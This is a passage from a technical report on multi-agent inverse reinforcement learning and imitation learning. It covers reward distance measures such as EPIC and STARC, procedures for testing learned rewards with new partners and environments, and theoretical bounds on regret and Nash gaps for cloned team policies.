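Sixteen real people also built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a person removed one block from a wall that was too tall, it removed others.

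The comparison with imitation was not on equal terms. The imitator was trained to predict 10,000 simulated building sessions, but it had only nine recordings of a human helping. AssistanceZero trained in a simulator that scored it against the real blueprints. It was also given the rule for turning a blueprint into points, so it had to infer only which house the person wanted. The problem is harder when the designer doesn't know what form the reward takes.

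### Robots with human teammates

A robot can learn about its teammate without inferring a reward. For *Socratic* (2025), an AI system that coaches teams, 40 people each worked with a robot teammate on two simulated tasks and labelled what they intended to do next, such as which box they would pick up. The system learned the people's policies and how their intentions changed from these data. This may be enough to notice when two teammates misunderstand each other, but a system that also has to decide which plan is better needs some measure of success.

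Another approach is to ask people what they prefer. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot learns a person's reward by asking which outcomes they prefer for themselves. At the same time, it learns how its own control policies affect those outcomes, which helps it choose informative questions. Asking can also resolve ambiguity about the reward that a team's behaviour leaves open. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a hunter who compares the two joint outcomes directly can rule out the misleading reward that fitted the noisy hunters' choices.

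In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between pairs of robot trajectories, and the researchers deployed the learned rewards on real robots. They had told participants what to prefer, for example that a robot arm should avoid passing over electronics. This let them check the learned reward against a correct answer, but the study therefore measured how well the method recovers an instruction, and people's own preferences may be less consistent.

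*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games. These games allow for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but not for the possibility that the person has none, for instance because some values can't be measured on a common scale. The objection matters little when the person is following a blueprint, but it is more serious for a question like how many of one's own soups a stranger's soup is worth. Oliveira and colleagues' participants gave a different answer after one minute with a helpful partner, so there may have been no fixed number to learn.

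## Testing a learned reward

A learned reward can fit the behaviour of its demonstrators, whether programs or people, and still train a bad team. A designer can test for this by comparing rewards on recorded steps, which takes seconds, or by training new teams and pairing them with partners they haven't trained with, which can take days. Each test misses errors that the other finds.

### Correlation with the true reward

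In a simulation, the designer usually knows the true reward. The simplest test is to correlate it with the learned reward on recorded steps not used for fitting. Adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, but shaping does. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor in four steps and gets a reward of 1 for the last step and 0 for the others. The learned reward equals this true reward plus undiscounted shaping, with potentials of 0, 5, 0, 5 and 0 at the five positions. The learned rewards for the four steps are then 5, −5, 5 and −4, and their correlation with the true rewards is about −0.5.

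| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | −5 | −4 |

Both rewards add up to 1 and favour the same behaviour in any environment, but their correlation is about −0.52. A designer who relied on correlation would therefore discard a good reward.

Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the steps, has the same problem. It can also be low when many steps have nearly equal rewards, because small errors then reverse their order. This may be why the reward that *MA-UITD* learned for continuous Simple Spread had a linear correlation of 0.83 with the true reward but a rank correlation of 0.39.

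Comparing total rewards over whole games removes the effect of shaping if every game starts and ends in the same states. If the starting state varies, its potential changes each game's total by a different amount.

### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

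$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. In the corridor, the average potential is 2. The shaping therefore averages −3 for random jumps from the second position, where the potential is 5, and 2 for random jumps from the first. For the first step, the formula gives $5-3-2=0$. The other steps give 0, 0 and 1, so the formula recovers the true reward apart from a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

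The distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

Here $K$ measures how much more often any step occurs under the optimal policies than in the test data. If those policies take a step that is missing from the test data, no finite $K$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

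Another weakness of EPIC is that its random jumps include impossible ones, such as from the first position straight to the fourth. A neural network trained on real steps may give meaningless values for these jumps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore proposed DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further with a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. One version uses the standard form

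$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

where $\pi$ is any fixed policy and $V^\pi$ its value under $R$. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

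STARC distances depend on the environment. If the agent in the corridor can only walk forward, a reward of −1 at the end is at distance 0 from a reward of 1, because there is only one policy to rank. EPIC gives this pair the maximum distance of 1. A designer should therefore compute STARC in the environment where the new team will work. This takes more computation than EPIC because the best STARC versions need value functions, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out. Estimates can also be poor in continuous environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards and 1.71 between opposite ones, so the figures were useful only for ranking.

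Skalse and colleagues leave teams to future work. If the agents share a reward, a designer can treat the joint action as a single agent's action. A distance of zero between two rewards then means that they rank all joint policies in the same order, so they have the same Nash equilibria. If each agent has its own reward, the designer can compute one distance per agent.

These distances can detect errors that don't show in the team's behaviour. The noisy stag hunters' choices fitted a misleading game in which hunting hare together was best. If all four joint actions are weighted equally, the EPIC distance between that game and the actual one is 0.54. A distance based only on equilibria would miss the error, because both games have the same equilibria. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) develops an equilibrium-based distance for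 one-shot games.

### Right on the recordings, wrong when a teammate errs

A learned reward can also match the true one on every recorded step and still be dangerous. Suppose the corridor has a door before the last step, and in every recording a partner holds it open. The learned reward is 0, 0, 0 and 1, which matches the true reward. If the partner lets the door close, the agent can wait without penalty for it to open again, or force it, which hurts the partner and has a true reward of −10. The recordings never show a closed door, and the learned reward happens to give 2 for forcing one.

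An agent trained on this reward earns 1 per game with the recorded partner, as the demonstrator did. With a partner who lets the door close in one game out of ten, it earns 1 in nine games and −9 in the tenth, an average of 0. An agent trained on the true reward would still earn 1 per game. More recordings of the careful partner would not reveal the error in the learned reward.

Gleave and colleagues designed a similarly misleading reward, "Mirage", for a single agent that has to steer around a wall to a goal. It is correct except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps taken by an expert, its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.0001. On a mixture of expert and random play, the distance was 0.40, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the goal into the area where the reward is wrong. For a team, the mixture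 should also include games in which one agent at a time makes mistakes.

### Training new policies on the reward

The most direct test is to train new policies on the learned reward and measure how well they do the task. Gleave and colleagues did this for several rewards, first with the original wall and then with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, mixed play | Policy trained during fitting | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
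|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from ranked behaviour | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In tests of AIRL, the single-agent method behind MA-AIRL, the policies trained while fitting the reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward failed badly. The learned reward was reasonable only for the steps that the original policies took. Like the returns of those original policies, the published returns for MA-AIRL and *MA-UITD* don't show whether new policies trained on the learned reward would do well.

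Retraining can also give the wrong result. A correct reward fails the test if the learning algorithm finds a poor policy, as when two agents in a stag hunt settle on hunting hare. The test also doesn't detect errors in the reward that have no effect on behavior in the test environment. For example, if the true order of preference for three destinations is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B, the agent goes to A either way. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three, instead of B.

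Failures of the learning algorithm are harder to rule out for teams. Independent policy gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium if they share a reward, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that a shared reward plus a term for each agent's own action is enough. Rewards fitted separately to each agent may meet neither condition, so a designer should repeat training from several starting points before blaming the reward.

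### The same reward with different partners

Agents that train together learn to play with each other, so a good result is little evidence of how they would do with anyone else. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why a reward that passes the retraining test may fail with new partners. They start from a simple way to learn rewards in a game with $N$ players.

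1. Estimate every player's policy from the recordings, for instance by behavioural cloning.
2. Pick one player and hold the others to their estimated policies, which leaves a single-agent problem.
3. Solve that problem with a single-agent inverse method, then repeat for the next player.

This avoids computing equilibria and works even if the game has several. A policy trained on the single-agent method's reward must earn within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator, whatever the true reward in the class considered. Fu and colleagues prove that the demonstrated behaviour is then an equilibrium of the learned rewards, up to $\epsilon$. For one-shot games, they also prove that if no demonstrator could gain more than $\delta$ by deviating, no player can gain more than $2N\epsilon+\delta$ in the actual game by deviating from the learned policies. The second result requires that players not affect each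 other's transitions, which is rarely true in games with many steps.

Errors in the cloned policies add up to

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}N c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to $\epsilon$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $c$ the largest error in any player's action probabilities. With two players, $\gamma=0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and an error of only 0.001, this is 40, when the most a player could earn is 100. The actual damage may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak for long games.

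The learned reward cannot depend on what the other players do, because the method held their behaviour fixed. It contains only the row of the payoff table for the partner's recorded behaviour. Fu and colleagues show the consequences with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. If both swerve, they get 0.

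In the recordings, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight, which is a Nash equilibrium. The method learned a reward of 0.255 for the first driver to swerve and −0.245 to go straight, and for the second driver −0.233 to swerve and 0.267 to go straight. These rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly, but they remove the conflict between the drivers. An agent trained on the second driver's reward would go straight whoever it met. If it met another driver who did the same, it would lose 10, whereas it would lose only 1 by swerving.

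To exclude such rewards, Fu and colleagues introduce player-agnostic rationality. A learned reward $\hat R^i$ has this property if, for every policy $\pi^{-i}$ of the other players,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi^i}\hat R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\max_{\pi^i}R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\Big|<\epsilon$$

where $R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$ is agent $i$'s total reward. As a test this is too lenient, since it compares only the best totals. A reward that swapped the values of two actions would pass and still recommend the wrong one. It is safer to train a best response to each new partner on the learned reward, then score it on the true reward.

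Fu and colleagues suggest two ways to get a reward that works with new partners. One is to record the same agent with different partners, which they did not test. The other is to restrict the possible rewards until each equilibrium fits only one of them. Common types of auction allow this because the rules are known and only the bidder's valuation of the item is unknown.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on simulated auctions with four bidders. The chance of winning rose gradually with the bid, which made the payoffs easier to optimise. The estimated average valuations approached the true ones in all three types of auction. They then lowered the average valuations of one bidder's rivals by 1 and measured that bidder's payoff in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid.

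| Bidder | Original rivals | Rivals with lower valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its true valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Learned valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Learned neural network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Cloned bidding policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The neural network reward did no better than cloning against the new rivals. Learning a reward helped only when the designer specified the whole payoff except for one number. Designers of kitchen robots rarely know that much about the payoff.

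In Keep-Away, a Markov game much like Simple Push, the method had a Nash gap of 0.067, compared with 0.032 for cloning, 0.033 for MA-GAIL and 41.3 for random play. Fu and colleagues consider the three learning methods roughly equal. But the agent seeking the landmark earned −6.5 with their method and −3.9 with cloning, so a small Nash gap does not guarantee that a player does as well as its demonstrator.

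Later work has made the conditions for identifying a reward more precise. Freihaut and Ramponi extended the warning about ambiguity from particular learned rewards to the whole feasible set, and added the sample sizes missing from Fu and colleagues' analysis. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* proves that, in zero-sum games with noisy players, behaviour determines both the reward weights and the noise level if the features give enough independent equations, the players don't choose uniformly at random and the designer fixes the weights' overall size. Villin and Dimitrakakis supplied the theory for recording the same agent with different partners. A higher altruism setting did not always make their program more helpful, which only a test with the intended partner revealed.

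### Changed environments

A learned reward should have its greatest advantage over a copied policy when the environment changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested this for single agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, recorded either in one environment or in a set of ten. The ten environments differed from each other either by about the same amount or by uneven amounts. The paper measured each method's largest loss across 1,000 new environments, which this report multiplies by 100.

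| What the method learned from | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Learned reward, ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned reward, most informative environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy. Villin and colleagues prove that part of the loss comes from aspects of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any recorded environment, so more demonstrations there can't reduce it. If a reward fails this test, the designer should record demonstrations in different environments, which need not be solvable. In a set of random mazes, the method for choosing environments often picked ones with every goal blocked. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same.

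If new environments are hard to arrange, recordings of other agents may help. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* pools recordings of agents with different rewards in the same environment, so an agent doesn't have to visit every state as long as others visit the ones it misses.

For teams, the designer should also test with new environments and new partners together. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that agents trained to cooperate on one task fail on very similar ones. Agents that trained with a single partner across many generated tasks cooperated better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. The variety of environments taught them general habits of cooperation, so testing new partners in only one environment may mislead the designer about how well an agent cooperates.

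### When no true reward exists

With recordings of people or animals, there is no true reward to compare the learned one with. A designer can still check whether the learned reward predicts behaviour in recordings left out of the fitting, preferably with different partners or in a different environment. But this test can't distinguish rewards that predict the same behaviour, such as those in the two Stag Hunt games.

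People can also rank recorded games. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for pairs of games:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

The reward and the person order $P$ pairs the same way and $Q$ pairs in opposite ways. The reward alone ties $X_0$ pairs, and the person alone ties $Y_0$. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. If they order seven of ten pairs the same way and two in opposite ways, and the reward alone ties the last pair, the coefficient is 0.53. In a team with individual rewards, each member should rank the games separately.

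One advantage of rankings for teams is that in an environment without randomness, as *ARMS* (2026) proves, replacing each agent's reward with one that ranks outcomes in the same order leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. With randomness, the size of the differences between rewards also matters. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as 0, 1 and 100, but a one-in-ten chance of the highest reward, with 0 otherwise, is better than a certain 1 only in the second set.

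Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data. Rewards that are close to each other are more likely to be correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption, for example that the demonstrators know each other's goals, because a false assumption could cause the same error in each reward.

Finally, people can judge the new team's behaviour, but video alone may not be enough. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters watched simulated robots trained on rewards that language models had written. Their judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for assistive care. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.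 Raters should see measurements such as force and speed as well as the video.

### A test procedure

The cheapest tests come first, because a failure there makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Score recordings left out of the fitting, random play and a few known failures, such as a cook who loiters at the pot. Stop if a failure scores as well as the demonstrations.
2. Compare the reward with the true one, using EPIC or STARC, or with people's rankings if there is no true reward. Use a mixture of expert play, random play and games in which one teammate makes mistakes. Stop if the agreement breaks down once the mistakes are included.
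3. Freeze the reward and train several new teams from scratch. Stop if they outscore the demonstrators on the learned reward but do worse at the task. If they score lower on the learned reward as well, fix the training and repeat the test.
4. Replace one teammate at a time with a partner who is not in the recordings, including one who makes mistakes, and train a best response to each on the learned reward. Stop if it does worse than a cloned agent with the same partner, or if it harms the partner.
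5. Change the environment and train again. Stop if the new team does worse there than policies cloned in the old environment, because the reward then has no advantage over copying.
6. Run a supervised trial with people, in a layout and with partners that are both new. Stop if people do worse than they would without the agents, or if observers notice harm that the measure of success doesn't include.

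## Copying the demonstrators' policies directly

A cloned policy is the baseline that a learned reward has to improve on. Fitting one takes little compute, but its behavior is unconstrained in situations that the recordings don't contain. Recent theory proves that learning a reward doesn't by itself remove this weakness.

### Cloning each agent or the whole team

Per-agent cloning fits a separate policy for each agent to predict its actions from its own observations. Joint cloning fits a single policy to predict the team's joint action.

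Cloning the demonstrators separately gives the same result as cloning them jointly, with enough data, if they chose independently once they had seen the state. Otherwise the results can differ a lot. Suppose two cooks meet head-on in a corridor. In half of the recordings both step to their own left, and in the other half both step to their own right, so they always pass. Separate clones each step left half the time, so they block each other in half of their meetings. Joint clones never block each other, but they need a central controller or a common signal to make the choice.

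In a game with few states, cloning can be done by counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The clone then takes an action with probability equal to its share of the demonstrator's visits to that state. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) analyses clones that choose at random when a state never appears in the recordings.

### How errors accumulate

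Suppose each of four agents picks the right action 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. In 50 steps they make 200 choices, and the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. A single agent with the same accuracy has a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without an error. If the first error ruined all the steps after it, the four agents would complete about 21 good steps on average and the single agent about 39.

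Most slips are less costly than that, but one slip can lead to a state that the demonstrators never visited, where the clones are less reliable and slip again. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, measure the damage by the value gap,

$$\max_i\big(J_i(\pi_E)-J_i(\hat\pi)\big)$$

where $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward, $\pi_E$ the demonstrators' joint policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. If a joint clone's average error on the demonstrators' states is $\epsilon$ and the game lasts $H$ steps, the value gap is at most of order $\epsilon H^2$. There are $H$ chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to $H$ later steps.

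For joint inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the team as a single agent, the bound is of order $\epsilon H$. During training, the learner runs its policies in the environment, so it encounters the states that its own mistakes lead to. This is an advantage in long games. However, $\epsilon$ here measures a difference in average reward per step rather than in actions, so the two bounds aren't directly comparable.

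Changing how demonstrations are collected can also help. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) compared round-robin cloning with joint cloning on four simulated tasks. In round-robin cloning, a person steers one robot at a time beside half-trained teammates. Joint cloning used seemingly better data, the synchronised play of a team trained on the true reward, yet round-robin cloning matched or beat it on every task. Mattson and colleagues' explanation is that near-perfect demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from an error, whereas half-trained teammates keep creating situations that the demonstrator has to recover from.

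Round-robin cloning did 3.25 and 5.9 times as well as centralised cloning on two tasks with physical robots and human demonstrations. Some of that lead is probably because it is hard for one person to steer several robots at once.

### Adversarial imitation

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAGAIL (also written MA-GAIL), which uses a simulator to copy a team of demonstrators. Like the later MA-AIRL, it alternates between training a classifier for each agent and improving the policies in the simulator. But each classifier only distinguishes its agent's states and actions from the corresponding demonstrator's, and contains no separate reward network.

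Written as one objective, with $D^i$ as the estimated probability that a state and action came from the learner, this is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i\log D^i(s,a^i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D^i(s,a^i)\big)\Big]$$

This approach aims to make the learned team visit every state and take every action as often as the demonstrators did. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon showed in 2016 that, for a single agent, learning a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to matching these frequencies. A designer who only wants the policy can therefore match the frequencies directly.

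The theoretical justification is weaker for teams than for a single agent. In theory, each agent should match its demonstrator's behaviour when its teammates are the other demonstrators. Those demonstrators aren't available during training, so MAGAIL compares the learned team as a whole with the demonstrating team. The theory also assumes that the game has a unique equilibrium under the learned rewards.

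If the agents share a reward, one shared classifier can replace the separate ones. With 200 demonstrations, this version matched the demonstrators in a task where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, while cloning fell well short even with 400. In another task, walkers carried a long plank together. The demonstrators carried heavy loads on level ground, but the imitators carried lighter loads over bumps, so the demonstrated force was often too great. With ten demonstrations, the cloned walkers failed 39.8 per cent of the time and MAGAIL's walkers 26.2 per cent, but only MAGAIL's walkers had trained on the bumpy ground.

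### The value gap and the regret gap

A value gap of zero means that the learned team earns as much as the demonstrators when every agent follows its learned policy. Tang and colleagues ask what happens when one agent does something else. In their setting, a mediator such as a navigation app recommends an action to each agent, and the agents may ignore it. The regret of a joint policy is the most that any agent could gain by a deviation $\phi_i$:

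$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big(J_i(\pi,\phi_i)-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J_i(\pi,\phi_i)$ is agent $i$'s total reward when it deviates and everyone else follows $\pi$. When agents choose independently, the regret $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ is the Nash gap. The regret gap, $\mathcal{R}(\hat\pi)-\mathcal{R}(\pi_E)$, is the learned team's regret minus the demonstrators' regret.

An agent's gain from a deviation has three parts:

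$$J_i(\hat\pi,\phi_i)-J_i(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J_i(\hat\pi,\phi_i)-J_i(\pi_E,\phi_i)}_{\text{difference under the deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\pi_E,\phi_i)-J_i(\pi_E)}_{\text{gain against the demonstrators}}+\underbrace{J_i(\pi_E)-J_i(\hat\pi)}_{\text{value gap}}$$

Suppose a driver earns 10 by following the app, whether the app is the original or the copy. Leaving the route earns 8 under the original but 15 under the copy, because the copy sends the other cars elsewhere. The three parts are 7 (15 − 8), −2 (8 − 10) and 0 (10 − 10), so under the copy the driver gains 5 by leaving the route. The value gap is zero, and the incentive to leave comes entirely from how the copy responds to a deviation that the recordings don't show.

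Tang and colleagues prove that this part can be very large. In their example, the demonstrators begin with one joint action and then follow a chain of states that the recordings cover fully. If one agent chooses differently, the game enters a state that the recordings never show. The demonstrators' policies would keep the agent from gaining by this detour, but the learner has no recordings of how they would respond. The learner can match the frequency of every state and joint action exactly, which makes its value gap zero under every possible reward, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. If the detour gave a reward of 1 per step, it would be worth about 49 in a game of 50 steps. Unlimited recordings of the same team wouldn't help, because the team never takes the detour.

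### Learning a reward has the same weakness

Joint inverse reinforcement learning also fails in this game. Its training signal comes from differences between learned and recorded behaviour, and here there are none. The simulator shows where a deviation leads, but not what the demonstrators would have done there.

Some guarantee is possible if the demonstrators visit every state. Let $\beta$ be the share of time they spend in the state they visit least, and let $u$ limit how much one wrong step can cost the demonstrators before they recover. The regret gap of joint cloning is then at most of order

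$$\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}$$

and Tang and colleagues prove the same bound for joint inverse reinforcement learning. They also show that neither bound can be improved in general. The advantage that learning a reward had in long games disappears once teammates may deviate.

The factor $1/\beta$ is at least as large as the number of states, so it would be at least 3,420 in the small three-chef kitchen that Villin and Dimitrakakis used. It can also grow exponentially with the length of the game.

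### MALICE and BLADES

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid this factor. MALICE keeps the recordings but changes how much each one counts. In every round it simulates what would happen if one agent deviated from the current policy, for each possible deviation, and weights the cloning error in each state by

$$\frac{\text{frequency of the state after the deviation}}{\text{frequency of the state in the recordings}}$$

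MALICE then reduces the error for the worst deviation. If a state makes up 0.1 per cent of the recordings but 10 per cent of play after a deviation, MALICE multiplies an error there by 100, the ratio of the two shares. It still needs the demonstrators to visit every state, because otherwise the ratio is infinite.

BLADES does not require that condition, but it needs demonstrators who can answer questions. It also simulates every deviation, asks the demonstrators what they would do in the resulting states, and adds the answers to its data. Both algorithms achieve a regret gap of order $\epsilon uH$.

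Neither is practical as it stands, because the number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and five actions, an agent that ignores its recommendations can already choose among $5^{20}$ fixed rules, about 95 trillion. Tang and colleagues leave practical approximations to later work.

### How many recordings or questions are enough

*Learning Equilibria from Data* replaces the requirement that demonstrators visit every state with a weaker one. Its main text covers two players with opposed rewards, and an appendix extends the results to more players and other rewards. With $N$ recordings, the Nash gap of the cloned policies is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

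$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A_{\max}|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_{\max}|$ the larger player's number of actions. The coefficient $C$ concerns a player who plays the best response to the clone. It measures how much more often that player would visit a state, when facing the demonstrators, than the recordings do. States that no best response would reach don't matter. But if a best response leads to a state missing from the recordings, $C$ is infinite, and for any method that has only recordings there is a game in which the Nash gap stays large however many it has. This holds even if the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly.

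Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, sharpen this result with a game of only three states. Player 2 decides whether the game moves from the first state to the second, where neither player earns anything, or to the third, where they play a version of Matching Pennies that favours player 1. Against a competent opponent, player 2 avoids the third state, so it never appears in the recordings. A clone of player 1 therefore has no examples of how to play there, and player 2 can gain by moving the game to that state.

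The recordings therefore have to cover the states that a best response to *any* policy might reach. Let $C_{\max}$ be the corresponding coefficient and $g$ the Nash gap the designer will accept. Every method that works from recordings alone needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/g^2$ samples in some games, while cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/g^2$. Another method might depend less on $C_{\max}$, but none can improve on the $1/g^2$ rate without further assumptions, even if it learns a reward from the same recordings. Cloning is therefore rate-optimal in $g$.

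A learner that can question the demonstrators no longer depends on coverage. *Learning Equilibria from Data* offers two algorithms for such a learner. MAIL-BRO needs on the order of $g^{-4}$ questions, where $g$ is the acceptable gap, and a solver that finds the best response to any policy. MURMAIL avoids the solver by steering play towards the responses the learner is most uncertain about, but it needs on the order of $g^{-8}$ questions, so halving the gap requires 256 times as many.

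MAIL-WARM, from the later paper, reduces this to $g^{-2}$, which is the best possible rate. It first learns to reach each state without using any task reward, then queries the demonstrators about what to do along the way. For 20 states, five actions and ten steps, the bound is still about ten trillion times $g^{-2}$, although real games may need far fewer queries.

| Method | Demonstrators answer questions | Further requirements | Guarantee |
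|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cloning | No | Recordings cover every state | Regret gap of order $\epsilon uH/\beta$ |
| Joint inverse reinforcement learning | No | Recordings cover every state; simulator | Regret gap of order $\epsilon uH/\beta$ |
| MALICE | No | Recordings cover every state; simulator; search over all deviations | Regret gap of order $\epsilon uH$ |
| BLADES | Yes | Simulator; search over all deviations | Regret gap of order $\epsilon uH$ |
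| Cloning, sample analysis | No | Finite $C_{\max}$ | Nash gap $g$ from order $C_{\max}^2/g^2$ samples |
| MAIL-BRO | Yes | Simulator; best-response solver | Nash gap $g$ from order $g^{-4}$ questions |
| MURMAIL | Yes | Simulator | Nash gap $g$ from order $g^{-8}$ questions |
| MAIL-WARM | Yes | Simulator | Nash gap $g$ from order $g^{-2}$ questions |

### When the copy is imperfect

In practice a designer knows roughly how well the clone predicts recorded actions and would like to infer from that how far the team is from an equilibrium (the Nash gap). Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) that this isn't possible in general. If the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, a learner that exactly matches every state-action frequency recovers that equilibrium. If either condition fails, the Nash gap can be nearly as large as the game allows.

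One of their examples shows that matching the demonstrators' states is not always enough, which matters for anyone who wants to learn from video that shows positions but not actions. In a cooperative game with three states, the demonstrators visit each state equally often, always choose the same action as each other, and earn an average of 2/3 per step. Another joint policy also visits each state equally often, but its agents choose different actions and lose 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a learner that matched only the states could end up with a discounted return about 167 points lower than the demonstrators'.

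For a given game and matching error, finding the smallest Nash gap among policies with that error is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even if the designer knows all the rewards.

A simple bound exists when each demonstrator's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. With $n$ agents and a cloning error of $\epsilon$, the Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

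For two agents, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.001, this is 40, when the largest possible gap is 200.

Few team tasks meet that condition, since the best action usually depends on what teammates do. Bergerault and colleagues therefore add a term $\delta(\epsilon)$ to the numerator, which measures how much an agent's best response can change when the others' policies change by $\epsilon$. In the ordinary Stag Hunt, for example, hunting stag remains the best response until the partner's chance of doing so falls to 1/4, so moderate cloning errors don't change it. In a riskier version, where a lone stag hunter loses 10, the best response switches to hare once the partner hunts hare one time in twelve, so even a clone that is right 90 per cent of the time is not a good enough partner.

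### Carrying a policy over to new states

The impossibility results treat every state as unrelated to every other. In a kitchen, a cook who has never stood on a particular square can still act sensibly there if it resembles squares in the recordings. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyse games in which each agent's rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, once averaged over the other demonstrators' actions. The recordings then only have to cover the features that a deviation would produce, not the exact states. Cloning needs a number of recordings of order

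$$\frac{H^5\,C_{\varphi}^2\,d\,B^2}{g^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C_\varphi$ measures how well the recordings cover the features and $B$ limits the size of the unknown weights. $C_\varphi$ is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and can be finite when $C_{\max}$ is infinite.

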